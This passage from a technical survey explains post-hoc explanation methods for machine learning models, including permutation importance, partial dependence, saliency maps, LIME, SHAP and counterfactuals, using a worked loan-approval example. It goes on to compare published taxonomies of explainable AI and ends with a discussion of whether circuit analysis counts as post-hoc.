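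In this population, a model that used only income would make the same decisions as the loan model. Shuffling income would reduce that model's accuracy by 0.5, and shuffling debt would not affect it. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the range of a feature's importance across all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model.

Permutation importance remains common. Debian's package of scikit-learn 1.8.0, a Python library, includes two worked examples of it, one about correlated features. Much recent research concerns such features. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that shuffling can produce retired children and people who finished school before they were born, much like some of the inputs that TREPAN generated. One of their remedies is to predict a feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction doesn't account for. *TRIP* (2025)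 offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated the scores. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) finds that permutation importance violates one of the paper's conditions for reliable explanations when features are correlated or redundant.

### Partial dependence

A feature's importance leaves open how the model's output changes as the feature changes. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed a way to plot this for models made of many small trees, and noted that it would work for any "black box". To find the partial dependence at a particular value, an analyst gives every example in the data that value, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's outputs. For *N* examples,

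partial dependence at *v* = (1/*N*) × the sum of *F*(*v*, other features of example *i*) over all *i*,

where *F* is the model. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve.

If every applicant's income is set to "unsteady", the loan model approves only the quarter of applicants who have both low debt and a long history. If every income is set to "steady", it approves the three quarters who have at least one of the two. Partial dependence on income therefore rises from 1/4 to 3/4. Unlike permutation importance, this figure doesn't depend on who repays, because it uses only the model's outputs.

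The average increase of 1/2 describes none of the eight applicants. Income makes no difference for the four whose other two conditions agree, and it determines the decision for the other four. An average can even hide a feature's effect entirely. If a lender approved people with either a steady income or low debt but not both, partial dependence on income would be flat at 1/2, although changing anyone's income would reverse their decision.

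Friedman knew that the curve describes a feature's effect completely only if the feature's contribution adds to that of the other features or multiplies it. He suggested also plotting curves for a few individual examples to see how much these vary. Researchers now call them individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. For income in the loan model, four of the eight curves are flat and four rise from 0 to 1. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) uses ICE curves to reveal interactions that the average hides.

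Friedman applied partial dependence to 13,317 garnets, using a model that predicted titanium concentration from other chemicals and the region where each garnet was found. Gallium and zirconium had the most influence. When either was at its lowest, the prediction hardly depended on the other, but the effect of each grew as the other increased. A plot of both elements together showed this pattern, which two separate curves would not have shown.

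Friedman also considered averaging only over examples that actually have the value in question, but rejected this because it mixes in the effects of related features. In the population where steady income and low debt always go together, the loan model approves everyone with a steady income and nobody without one, so this average would rise from 0 to 1 and include debt's effect as well as income's. Partial dependence would still rise from 1/4 to 3/4, but it would use predictions for applicants who don't exist.

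Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid most of these unrealistic cases. To plot the effect of age on predicted wages, an analyst might divide age into five-year bands. For each person between 30 and 35, the analyst compares the model's predictions at 30 and at 35 with other features unchanged, so nobody's age moves by more than five years. The average difference is how much the curve rises or falls across that band, and adding up these averages from band to band gives the whole curve.

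*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and ICE curves for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, supplements its partial dependence plots with ALE plots for job tenure, revenue per worker and age. Other methods build on partial dependence. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the spread between ICE curves to find regions where a feature's effect differs, then trains a readable model with separate curves for those regions.

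### Gradient saliency

Global summaries help little with image classifiers. A pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so its average effect means very little. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) instead estimated how much each pixel mattered in a single image.

They started from the simplest case. If a model's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how strongly that pixel affected the score. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but for images very close to a given image *I*₀, a weighted sum approximates it:

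*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*.

The weights *w* are the gradient of the score at *I*₀, so each one is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. Developers already use the backpropagation algorithm to calculate how a network's output depends on its parameters. It can also calculate how the output depends on the pixels, in a single pass through the network. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. For a colour image, it shows the largest of the absolute gradient values for red, green and blue.

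The method is model-specific in that it needs access to the network's internals, or at least its gradients. It would not work on the loan model, whose output jumps from "refuse" to "approve" and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is almost always zero. The smooth version, with three weights of 2 and a threshold of 3, has a useful gradient. It is 0.39 for each feature when an applicant meets two conditions, but only 0.09 when she meets all three, because the output is then already close to its maximum. Simonyan and colleagues used the network's raw score for a class, before the network converts it into a probability. The equivalent for the loan unit is the weighted total, whose gradient is 2 for every feature and applicant.

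To test whether the maps found the objects in photographs, Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 object-location competition. They treated the pixels in the top 5% of a map as part of the object and those in the bottom 30% as background, then used colour to classify the rest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which had trained on images with the objects' locations marked. The saliency method used training images labelled only with the objects' names, but it still did better than the team's entry from the year before, which had trained on locations and had an error rate of 50.0%.

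A saliency map shows where small changes would affect the score most. It doesn't show what would happen if an object disappeared. It also discards the sign of the gradient, so it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Simonyan and colleagues credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. *Methods Overview* still includes saliency maps among the main methods for neural networks.

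### LIME

A gradient describes only how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which makes larger changes to an input and fits a surrogate model to the resulting predictions. TREPAN's surrogate had tried to match a network on all inputs, but LIME's needs to match the model only on inputs similar to the one whose prediction it explains. A weighted sum of a few features may be enough for this, because a complicated curve can look almost straight over a short distance.

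LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

The first term is the squared difference between the outputs of the model *f* and the surrogate, with more weight (π) on inputs closer to the original. The second is a penalty for complexity. The method works as follows:

1. Describe the input in terms that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches make up an image, even if the model itself works with something else.
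2. Create altered versions by removing some of the words or greying out some of the patches at random.
3. Run the model on each version.
4. Give each version a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose a limited number of features, such as ten, and fit a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs.

We don't need to sample for the loan model, because we can use all eight applicants. If we weight them equally, the best-fitting sum gives each condition a coefficient of 0.5, the same as the rise in partial dependence. This fit is the same for every applicant, so it is not really local. To explain the approval of applicant 2, who has a steady income and low debt but a short history, we can give each other applicant less weight for every answer that differs from hers.

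| Factor applied for each differing answer | Steady income | Low debt | Long credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1/9 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach 1, 1 and 0. These limits match the effects of single changes to applicant 2. She would be refused without her income or without her low debt, and a longer history would make no difference. With a wider neighbourhood, history appears to matter because it matters for people unlike her. All three rows are correct results of the procedure, but a user who sees only one can't tell how much it depends on the choice of σ.

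Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that they had trained to use no more than ten words for any one prediction. They therefore knew which words each classifier used, and LIME found over 90% of them on average. They also used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting". This word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, a quirk of the dataset that would not have helped the classifier elsewhere.

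The choice of features limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain why. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no weighted sum will describe it well. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to users. For the loan model with equal weights, the R² is 0.75, and the sum gives applicant 2 a score of 0.75 instead of the model's 1.

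LIME also samples at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in how LIME produces its explanations. Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, call the method unstable for this reason, but still use it in a prototype that helps doctors diagnose diabetes. A random forest makes the prediction, LIME scores the features, and a language model rewrites the scores in ordinary language with background from a medical reference work. The language model could introduce errors of its own, so it also makes a separate diagnosis, and the system shows the reasons for that diagnosis only if it matches the forest's. The two agreed on 82% of the test patients.

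### Shapley values and SHAP

A feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The shares add up to that difference, whereas the sum of the LIME coefficients for applicant 2 has no particular meaning. Lloyd Shapley devised these values in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is in the group. For a model, the features replace the members and the output replaces the winnings.

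The calculation starts with the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Each step averages the model's output over everyone, with the revealed features fixed at the applicant's values. Each feature gets credit for the change in this average when it is revealed. That change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so the calculation averages each feature's credit over every possible order.

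For applicant 2, the calculation starts from the average approval rate of 1/2. Revealing her steady income first raises the rate to 3/4. Revealing her low debt next raises it to 1, since two conditions are enough for approval, and revealing her short history last changes nothing. The other orders give different figures.

| Order | Steady income | Low debt | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
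| Income, debt, history | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Income, history, debt | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| Debt, income, history | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Debt, history, income | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| History, income, debt | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| History, debt, income | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| **Average** | **+1/3** | **+1/3** | **−1/6** |

The averages are her Shapley values. They add up to 1/2, which is exactly the difference between her output of 1 and the average of 1/2. The general formula gives the same result without listing every order. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

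φᵢ = the sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *v*(*S*) is the average output when only the features in *S* are fixed, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Her credit history gets −1/6 because a short history usually makes approval less likely, although a longer one would not have changed this decision. An applicant who reads the number as advice would spend years building a credit history and gain nothing from this model. The numbers also depend on which applicants are used to compute the average, so a different mix would change them.

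Several researchers had already applied Shapley values to models. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) cites Lipovetsky and Conklin's work on regression from 2001 and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's on individual predictions from 2014. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature. They then proposed three conditions for such explanations:

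- Local accuracy: the numbers, together with the starting value, add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's number does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet all three. LIME fails local accuracy because its values sum to 0.75 for an applicant whose output is 1. However, the theorem applies only after someone has decided how to calculate the output when features are missing. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the missing features need substitute values. Lundberg and Lee define their version, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), by averaging over the values that the missing features are likely to take given the known ones. In practice, they often assume that features are independent,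 which lets them ignore the known ones when averaging. The loan calculation also does this, and its features are in fact independent.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression can recover the Shapley values if it uses a particular weighting. A set of *k* out of *n* features gets the weight

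(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of that size. The sum must match exactly when no features or all features are present. With fifteen features, a set of one or fourteen has a weight of 1/15, but a set of seven has a weight of only about 1/26,000. A set with almost no features shows what one feature does by itself, and a set with almost all of them shows what the model loses without one. LIME gives more weight only to inputs close to the original, whereas this method, Kernel SHAP, gives equal weight to both extremes. Lundberg and Lee also developed faster model-specific versions for linear models and deep networks.

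SHAP is now a standard method for feature attribution. Mannocci and colleagues describe it as better grounded in theory than LIME, and *Methods Overview* notes that analysts also combine its values across many predictions to describe a whole model. Borgonovo and colleagues, however, think it requires too much computation for large problems. They also point out that when it fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, it runs the model on impossible inputs, as permutation importance does.

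### Counterfactual explanations

People who receive an attribution often want to know what they could change. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in organisations, where engineers provide a ranking of features or partial dependence plots and decision-makers then ask how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention.

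Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. They had in mind people affected by automated decisions covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. These people could use the explanation without understanding the model, and the company would not have to reveal how the model works.

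The loan model refuses applicant 5, but it would approve her if she had either low debt or a long history. If the lender mentioned only her debt, she might pay down a large sum when waiting a year would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals for this reason.

To find a counterfactual for a model with numerical inputs, they turn training around. Their search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input *x*′ to minimise

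λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *x* is the original input, *y*′ is the desired output and *d* measures the distance between the two inputs. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. Starting it from several random points can produce several counterfactuals.

The results depend heavily on how *d* measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and the number of missed payments by one, a £5,000 raise adds 0.5 to the distance and one fewer missed payment adds 1. Using absolute changes also helps keep explanations short. Two changes of half a unit give the same distance as a single change of one unit, whereas with squared changes they would give half the distance, so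 the search would tend to alter many features slightly.

Wachter and colleagues used a small network to show the effect of a poor distance measure. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the researchers searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. When they used squared changes without scaling the features, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With scaling, it raised the grade average to 2.9 and the exam score from 18.3 to 34.1. The search also gave race meaningless values, such as 0.3, until they restricted race to the two values in the data.

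With that restriction, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network scored white students, but their counterfactuals left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

The same kind of search can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model give a different answer. In an image, these changes may be invisible to a person, and would then explain nothing. A useful counterfactual has to describe a situation that could occur, and the distance formula alone doesn't guarantee that.

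*Methods Overview* considers counterfactuals well suited to justifying individual decisions, because they report what the model actually outputs for a given input. It describes LIME and SHAP as a kind of model on top of the model, and so perhaps less suitable when the stakes are high. Some newer methods combine counterfactuals with rules. One of them, LORE, generates inputs similar to the one in question and derives both a rule and counterfactuals from the model's outputs. Mannocci and colleagues list it as an alternative to LIME and SHAP in their clinical system.

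### Explaining with examples

A final group of methods explains a model by showing cases instead of features. Prototypes are typical members of a class. For a model that predicts who earns over $50,000, Bodria and colleagues give the example of a person aged between 35 and 60 with a college or master's degree. *Methods Overview* pairs prototypes with "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. A method can also show similar past cases, or influential instances, which are the training examples that most affected a prediction. One way to find influential instances is to remove a training example, train the model again and see whether the prediction changes. Developers can use influential instances to decide which data to check, but finding them requires the training data as well as the model.

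Examples are easy to understand, but people must work out for themselves which features matter, and the choice of examples can mislead them. Three kinds of applicant differ from applicant 5 in only one answer. The model refuses one of them (applicant 8, who has an unsteady income) and approves the other two (applicants 2 and 3). If the lender shows applicant 5 only applicant 8, her refusal looks like the normal outcome for people like her, whereas seeing all three would show her both of the changes that would get her approved. Mannocci and colleagues include among the options for their clinical system both exemplars (similar cases with the same prediction) and counter-exemplars (similar cases with a different prediction).

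## Where classifications put post-hoc methods and rule extraction, 2016 to 2025

Andrews and colleagues' 1995 classification covered only rule extraction. By 2016, permutation importance, partial dependence, saliency maps and LIME were also available, and researchers began to propose schemes that covered all of these. The schemes differ mainly in whether they sort methods by the question a person is asking, the problem to solve, the technique, or the stage of a model's development. Rule extraction has a different label in each scheme.

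### Sorting by question

In 2016, Lipton divided the field into transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" A model can be transparent at three levels. Simulatability means that people can step through the whole model; decomposability means that they can make sense of each input, parameter and calculation separately; and algorithmic transparency means that they understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. Post-hoc explanations include text, visualisations, local explanations and examples.

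TREPAN's decision tree is a readable model that describes an unreadable one, and it doesn't fit any of Lipton's four post-hoc types well. It covers all inputs, so it isn't local, and it is neither a picture nor an example. It also differs from Lipton's main case of a text explanation, which is a sentence from a second model trained to write explanations. Lipton discusses decision trees and rule lists only as models in their own right, which lose their transparency if they grow too large.

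Lipton calls the division useful but "not absolute", because some post-hoc analyses are meant to show what particular parameters do, which is a question about transparency. M-of-N is an early example because it starts with a trained network, but its rules describe what individual units compute.

### Sorting by problem

Guidotti and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2018 that sorts methods by the problem they solve. As Bodria and colleagues summarise it, the scheme first separates explanation by design from black-box explanation, then divides black-box explanation into three problems:

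- Model explanation accounts for the whole logic of a model.
- Outcome explanation gives the reasons for one output.
- Black-box inspection produces a visual representation that helps people understand how the model works.

Rule extraction belongs under model explanation. A regulator wanting to check the lender's model before it goes into use has a model explanation problem. Applicant 5 wants to know why the model refused her, which is an outcome explanation problem. Partial dependence plots fit under inspection, but they also describe the model's behaviour across all inputs, so the categories overlap. Bodria and colleagues later reorganised the scheme by type of data, because a method that suits tables may not suit images.

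Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, used a similar division. One group of methods explains what the model has learned, and the other explains why it behaved as it did in a particular case. Each group is divided into model-specific and model-agnostic methods. Mitros and Mac Namee describe rule extraction, which they call rule induction, as the most common model-agnostic way to explain what a model has learned. One of their examples is BETA, which searches for a short set of rules that agrees with the model and has few overlaps.

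Some of their other examples are harder to justify. One of their model-specific methods is an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it has learned. They describe it as interpretable by design, so it is not a post-hoc method, and they acknowledge that some of the work they cover could belong under transparency.

### Sorting by technique

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) reviews about 400 publications and separates transparent models from post-hoc methods. It divides the post-hoc methods into six techniques: text, visualisation, examples, feature relevance, local explanation and simplification. Simplification, which includes rule extraction, means using the trained model to build "a whole new system" that is less complex but behaves as much like the original as possible.

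The translucency criterion from 1995 still subdivides this category. For example, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort rule extraction methods for support vector machines by how much of the model and training data each one uses. These models classify inputs using a boundary that depends on a few training examples, called support vectors. Some methods use only the support vectors, while others also use the boundary or the rest of the training data.

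The six techniques overlap. "Local" describes how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers, while the other labels describe its form or how it is produced, so a local explanation can also fit another label. The definition of text explanations includes any method that generates symbols to represent how a model works, which would cover if-then rules.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME under both local explanations and simplification. They also treat it as a kind of rule extraction. They write that almost all model-agnostic simplification is based on rule extraction, give LIME as one of the best-known examples, and introduce G-REX, a rule-learning program, as "another approach to rule extraction".

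LIME does resemble TREPAN. Both query a model and fit a simpler one to its answers, and we can measure the fidelity of both. LIME's output can sometimes even become a rule. For applicant 2, who has a steady income, low debt and a short credit history, LIME's coefficients approach 1, 1 and 0 as the neighbourhood shrinks. The surrogate then approaches

steady income + low debt − 1,

where each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The result is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 or less otherwise. If we count anything above 0.5 as approval, this is the rule "if steady income and low debt, approve", which is one of the three rules that subset search extracts from the loan model.

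However, the other two rules are missing, because neither applies to applicant 2. If we used this surrogate for everyone, it would refuse applicants 3 and 4, whom the model approves, so it would match the model on only 6 of 8 inputs. LIME has therefore not built "a whole new system", though this is not a fault in a local explanation. The conversion to a rule was also unusually easy. If LIME gives ten words in a review ten different weights, there may be no short equivalent rule.

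LIME is more accurately called a local surrogate. TREPAN is a global surrogate whose output is a tree. M-of-N also produces rules, but it does so by simplifying the network's weights instead of fitting a new model to the network's outputs, so TREPAN works more like LIME than like M-of-N.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues conclude in their review that rule extraction dominates model-agnostic explanation, but they count LIME and its variants as rule extraction. Without these methods, rule extraction's lead would be smaller and might disappear.

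### Sorting by stage

Bahador Khaleghi's *The How of Explainable AI* (Towards Data Science, 2019) classifies explainability by stage of model development. Pre-modelling explainability concerns the data, explainable modelling concerns the model's design, and post-modelling explainability covers everything after training. Khaleghi considers the first two relatively minor areas of interest. Pastor's university lecture slides, *Explainable AI* (2024), use the same three stages. Their examples of pre-modelling work include exploring a dataset, documenting it, and choosing features that people can understand.

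Rule extraction, LIME, SHAP and most of the others are all post-modelling methods, so the stage alone doesn't distinguish them. Khaleghi therefore also sorts these methods by what they explain, what drives the explanation, what form it takes, and how to compute it. TREPAN, for example, explains a network's decisions in terms of input features, presents the explanation as a decision tree, and computes the tree by fitting it to the network's outputs. A method that finds influential training examples has a different driver, because it explains an output in terms of the training data.

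Pastor's version adds scope, with subgroups of the data as a middle level between global and local. Rules can also be local, as in Pastor's example that a married person in the US who works more than 45 hours a week earns over $50,000. Such rules explain only one person's prediction and often come from a local surrogate.

Explanations classed under the modelling stage are not necessarily more trustworthy. Pastor classes a framework called TED as explainable modelling. TED trains a model on human-written reasons as well as correct answers, so that the model gives a reason with each prediction. Pastor warns that these reasons may reflect what people expect rather than how the model made its prediction.

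### Six methods on every axis

The table below places six methods in each scheme. Where a scheme's authors did not discuss a method, the entry applies their definitions.

| | TREPAN | M-of-N | LIME | SHAP | Saliency map | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type (Lipton) | No clear place | No clear place | Local | Local | Local | Local or example |
| Problem (Guidotti and colleagues) | Model explanation | Model explanation | Outcome explanation | Outcome explanation | Outcome explanation | Outcome explanation |
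| Technique (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | Simplification | Simplification | Simplification and local | Feature relevance | Feature relevance and visual | Feature relevance |
| Stage | Post-modelling | Post-modelling, but needs a suitable network | Post-modelling | Post-modelling | Post-modelling | Post-modelling |
| What it explains | All decisions | Each unit, then all decisions | One output | One output | One output | One output |
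| What drives it | Input features | Input features and hidden units | Input features | Input features | Input features | Input features |
| Form | Decision tree | Rules | Weighted sum | One number per feature | Heat map | Altered input |
| How to compute it | Fit a tree to the model's answers | Group and average weights | Fit a sum to answers near one input | Average over sets of known features | Calculate a gradient | Search for a nearby input |
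| Scope | Global | Global | Local | Local | Local | Local |
| Access | Model-agnostic | Model-specific | Model-agnostic | Either | Model-specific | Either |

Several entries need qualification. Because M-of-N needs a network whose weights fall into groups, it belongs partly to explainable modelling in the stage scheme.

SHAP has no single entry for access because the name covers both a definition of the numbers and several ways to calculate them. Kernel SHAP only queries the model, while other versions use the internals of a particular kind of model. Mitros and Mac Namee call SHAP model-specific because they cite the version for groups of decision trees. The access a counterfactual method needs depends on how it searches. Trying all eight inputs to the loan model only requires querying it, but a search that follows gradients needs access to them.

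Scope often depends on how someone uses a method. Analysts can combine local SHAP values into a global summary, and SpRAy groups similar heat maps from many images to find patterns in how a network classifies them. Conversely, an applicant's path through an extracted tree can explain a single decision, as long as the tree gives the same result as the model for that applicant.

"Feature relevance" is an awkward label for counterfactuals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define feature relevance as giving each variable a relevance score, but a counterfactual contains no scores. Pastor groups counterfactuals with examples, which fits their form better, although the person described in a counterfactual usually doesn't exist.

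### What reviews of the schemes found

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), Speith compared eleven papers published between 2019 and 2021, without claiming to cover the field systematically. Some of the papers sorted methods by how they work, and others by what they produce. A third group used several separate dimensions, such as stage, scope and access. A fourth group, which includes Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' paper, combined all three approaches.

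Speith found that the same method often had different labels. LIME was labeled a surrogate model in one paper, an explanation by simplification in another, and a feature importance method in a third. These labels are compatible, since LIME fits a surrogate to measure importance, but a newcomer could easily think they conflict. "Simplification" can also mislead, because it sounds as if someone has simplified the original model.

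Other differences are real disagreements. Two of the papers distinguish between methods that alter the input and methods that use the network's gradients or structure. One puts DeepLIFT in the first group and Integrated Gradients in the second, and the other does the reverse. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Both methods use a second input as well as the network's internals, which may explain the confusion.

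Speith is most critical of the mixed schemes. They show their categories side by side, as if each method belonged in only one, but LIME could plausibly go in all four categories that these schemes share. Some also leave no room for model-specific methods that are local or visual, such as saliency maps, which are both.

Speith proposes a combined scheme with separate dimensions for stage, scope, access, functioning, result and output format, and allows a method to have more than one value on a dimension. This would remove most of the conflicts over LIME, but not every disagreement, since Speith labels the result of a counterfactual as feature relevance. A scheme can also have too many dimensions for a quick overview, as in one of the eleven papers, which lists more than thirty. Speith also suggests a searchable database of methods and a series of questions to help people choose one. No row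 in the table above shows whether an explanation is true of the model, and Speith mentions fidelity as a possible further dimension.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) reviewed more than 70 surveys and discussed over 50 of them in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*. Their scheme follows the steps of building an explanation system: defining the task and the model, choosing the properties of the explanation method, and then choosing measures of its quality.

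They define post-hoc methods as those that derive an explanation from a "helper model" without changing the original. The helper may imitate the whole model or only one aspect of it. This definition fits TREPAN and LIME, and it can be stretched to cover saliency maps, which rely on a linear approximation of the network. It doesn't fit counterfactuals, which show the original model's own output for a different input, or permutation importance, which also has no helper model.

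Schwalbe and Finzel also equate newer terms with older ones, matching "model-agnostic" with "pedagogical", "model-specific" with "decompositional", and "hybrid" with "eclectic". The match is imperfect because the older terms also describe how a method builds its rules. A decompositional method has to be model-specific because it writes rules for individual units. Gradient saliency is also model-specific, but it does not describe any individual unit.

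Even with these definitions, rule extraction methods are hard to classify. Schwalbe and Finzel call validity interval analysis model-agnostic, although it needs every weight in the network to prove a rule. DeepRED extracts rules from networks with many layers. Schwalbe and Finzel call it eclectic because it uses the outputs of the intermediate layers, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as an extension of the decompositional approach.

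### What the proposals of 2025 change

*Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* (2025) proposes three axes: intrinsic or extrinsic, model-specific or model-agnostic, and local or global. An intrinsic explanation comes from the model's own structure, and an extrinsic one from a separate method. The paper presents this as an advance on schemes that use only one or two axes. However, in 2022 Speith had already identified stage, access and scope as the core dimensions of several schemes, and these are almost the same three axes.

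The paper's attempt to tie the axes to a strict distinction between interpretability and explainability, which it takes from a 2024 work by Dib, is newer. Rule extraction shows that this distinction is still unclear. In one passage, interpretability means understanding a model's behaviour as a whole, and explainability means justifying each prediction. An extracted tree would then provide interpretability, because it is global. In another passage, interpretability comes from the model itself and explainability comes from additional methods, so the same tree would provide explainability.

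*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes a bigger change by replacing the classification of methods with a design process. Designers work through who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to provide it, and consider the ethical effects of each choice. The lender could then use rule extraction for an auditor and a counterfactual for an applicant, both for the same model. The older axes remain useful, since a designer who has decided on a global explanation still needs to know which methods provide one.

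### Explaining a model that is already readable

Most of the schemes begin by separating readable models from those that need post-hoc explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mark post-hoc analysis as "not needed" in a table for linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule-based models and a few others. But they write in the text that even regression models may need post-hoc explanation, mainly visualisation, when the audience is not expert.

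Logistic regression shows why. If a model gives low debt a coefficient of 0.69, low debt doubles an applicant's odds of approval. That raises a 50% chance of approval to 67%, but a 90% chance only to 95%. Anyone can read the coefficient, but an applicant needs the calculation to see how it affects their chances. Presentation also matters. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when they saw probabilities and 46% when they saw natural frequencies, such as "9 out of 100 people".

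Size is another reason. Speith points out that a very large decision tree may be impossible to grasp as a whole, although a person can still follow the path to one decision. A short summary of such a tree would be a post-hoc explanation of a model that is in principle interpretable by design.

Researchers also test post-hoc methods on readable models, where they can compare the explanation with the model itself. *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* applies LIME to a logistic regression and a decision tree that classify breast cancer cases, to assess how relevant and robust LIME's explanations are. The comparison still takes some care. For example, LIME's coefficient for applicant 2's steady income was 0.5, 0.625 or 0.82 in the three neighbourhoods tried earlier, and the rule "at least two of three" contains none of these numbers.

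These cases suggest that "post-hoc" describes an explanation better than it describes a model. For example, even if a lender published its whole rule list, a refused applicant might still want to know the smallest change that would get her approved.

### Whether circuit analysis counts as post-hoc

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the parts of a trained network do in order to work out how it computes its outputs. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together perform a particular task. Circuit analysis is post-hoc if methods are classified by stage, because it starts with a trained network and doesn't change it, but it belongs under transparency if they are classified by Lipton's questions, because it is about how the model works. If it succeeds, it gives people the decomposability that the network lacked when training ended.

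The surveys already count some work related to the study of circuits as post-hoc. Lipton includes a method that alters an image to strengthen the response of chosen hidden units. In one network, this made dog faces appear throughout the image, probably because the training images included so many animals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide research on image networks into methods that trace an output back to parts of the input and methods that examine what intermediate layers respond to, and they discuss both under post-hoc explanation. However, to understand a circuit, a researcher needs to know how its units work together as well as what each one responds to.

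Decompositional rule extraction did this for small networks. Suppose two networks make the same eight loan decisions in different ways. The first has a single unit that adds up the three conditions. The second has three hidden units, one for each pair of conditions, and an output unit that turns on if any hidden unit is on.

TREPAN uses only the networks' answers, so it can produce the same tree for both, whose only test is whether at least two of the three conditions hold. M-of-N would extract one rule from the first network and four from the second, one for each unit. If someone switched off the second network's hidden unit for steady income and low debt, that network would refuse applicant 2, who meets only those two conditions, but would still approve applicant 1, who meets all three. A reader could predict this from the four rules but not from the tree.

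Explanations from circuit analysis and M-of-N are stronger claims than those from TREPAN, LIME or SHAP, because they describe how the network reaches its answers as well as what the answers are. The label "post-hoc" covers both kinds of claim, so it doesn't show what evidence an explanation needs.

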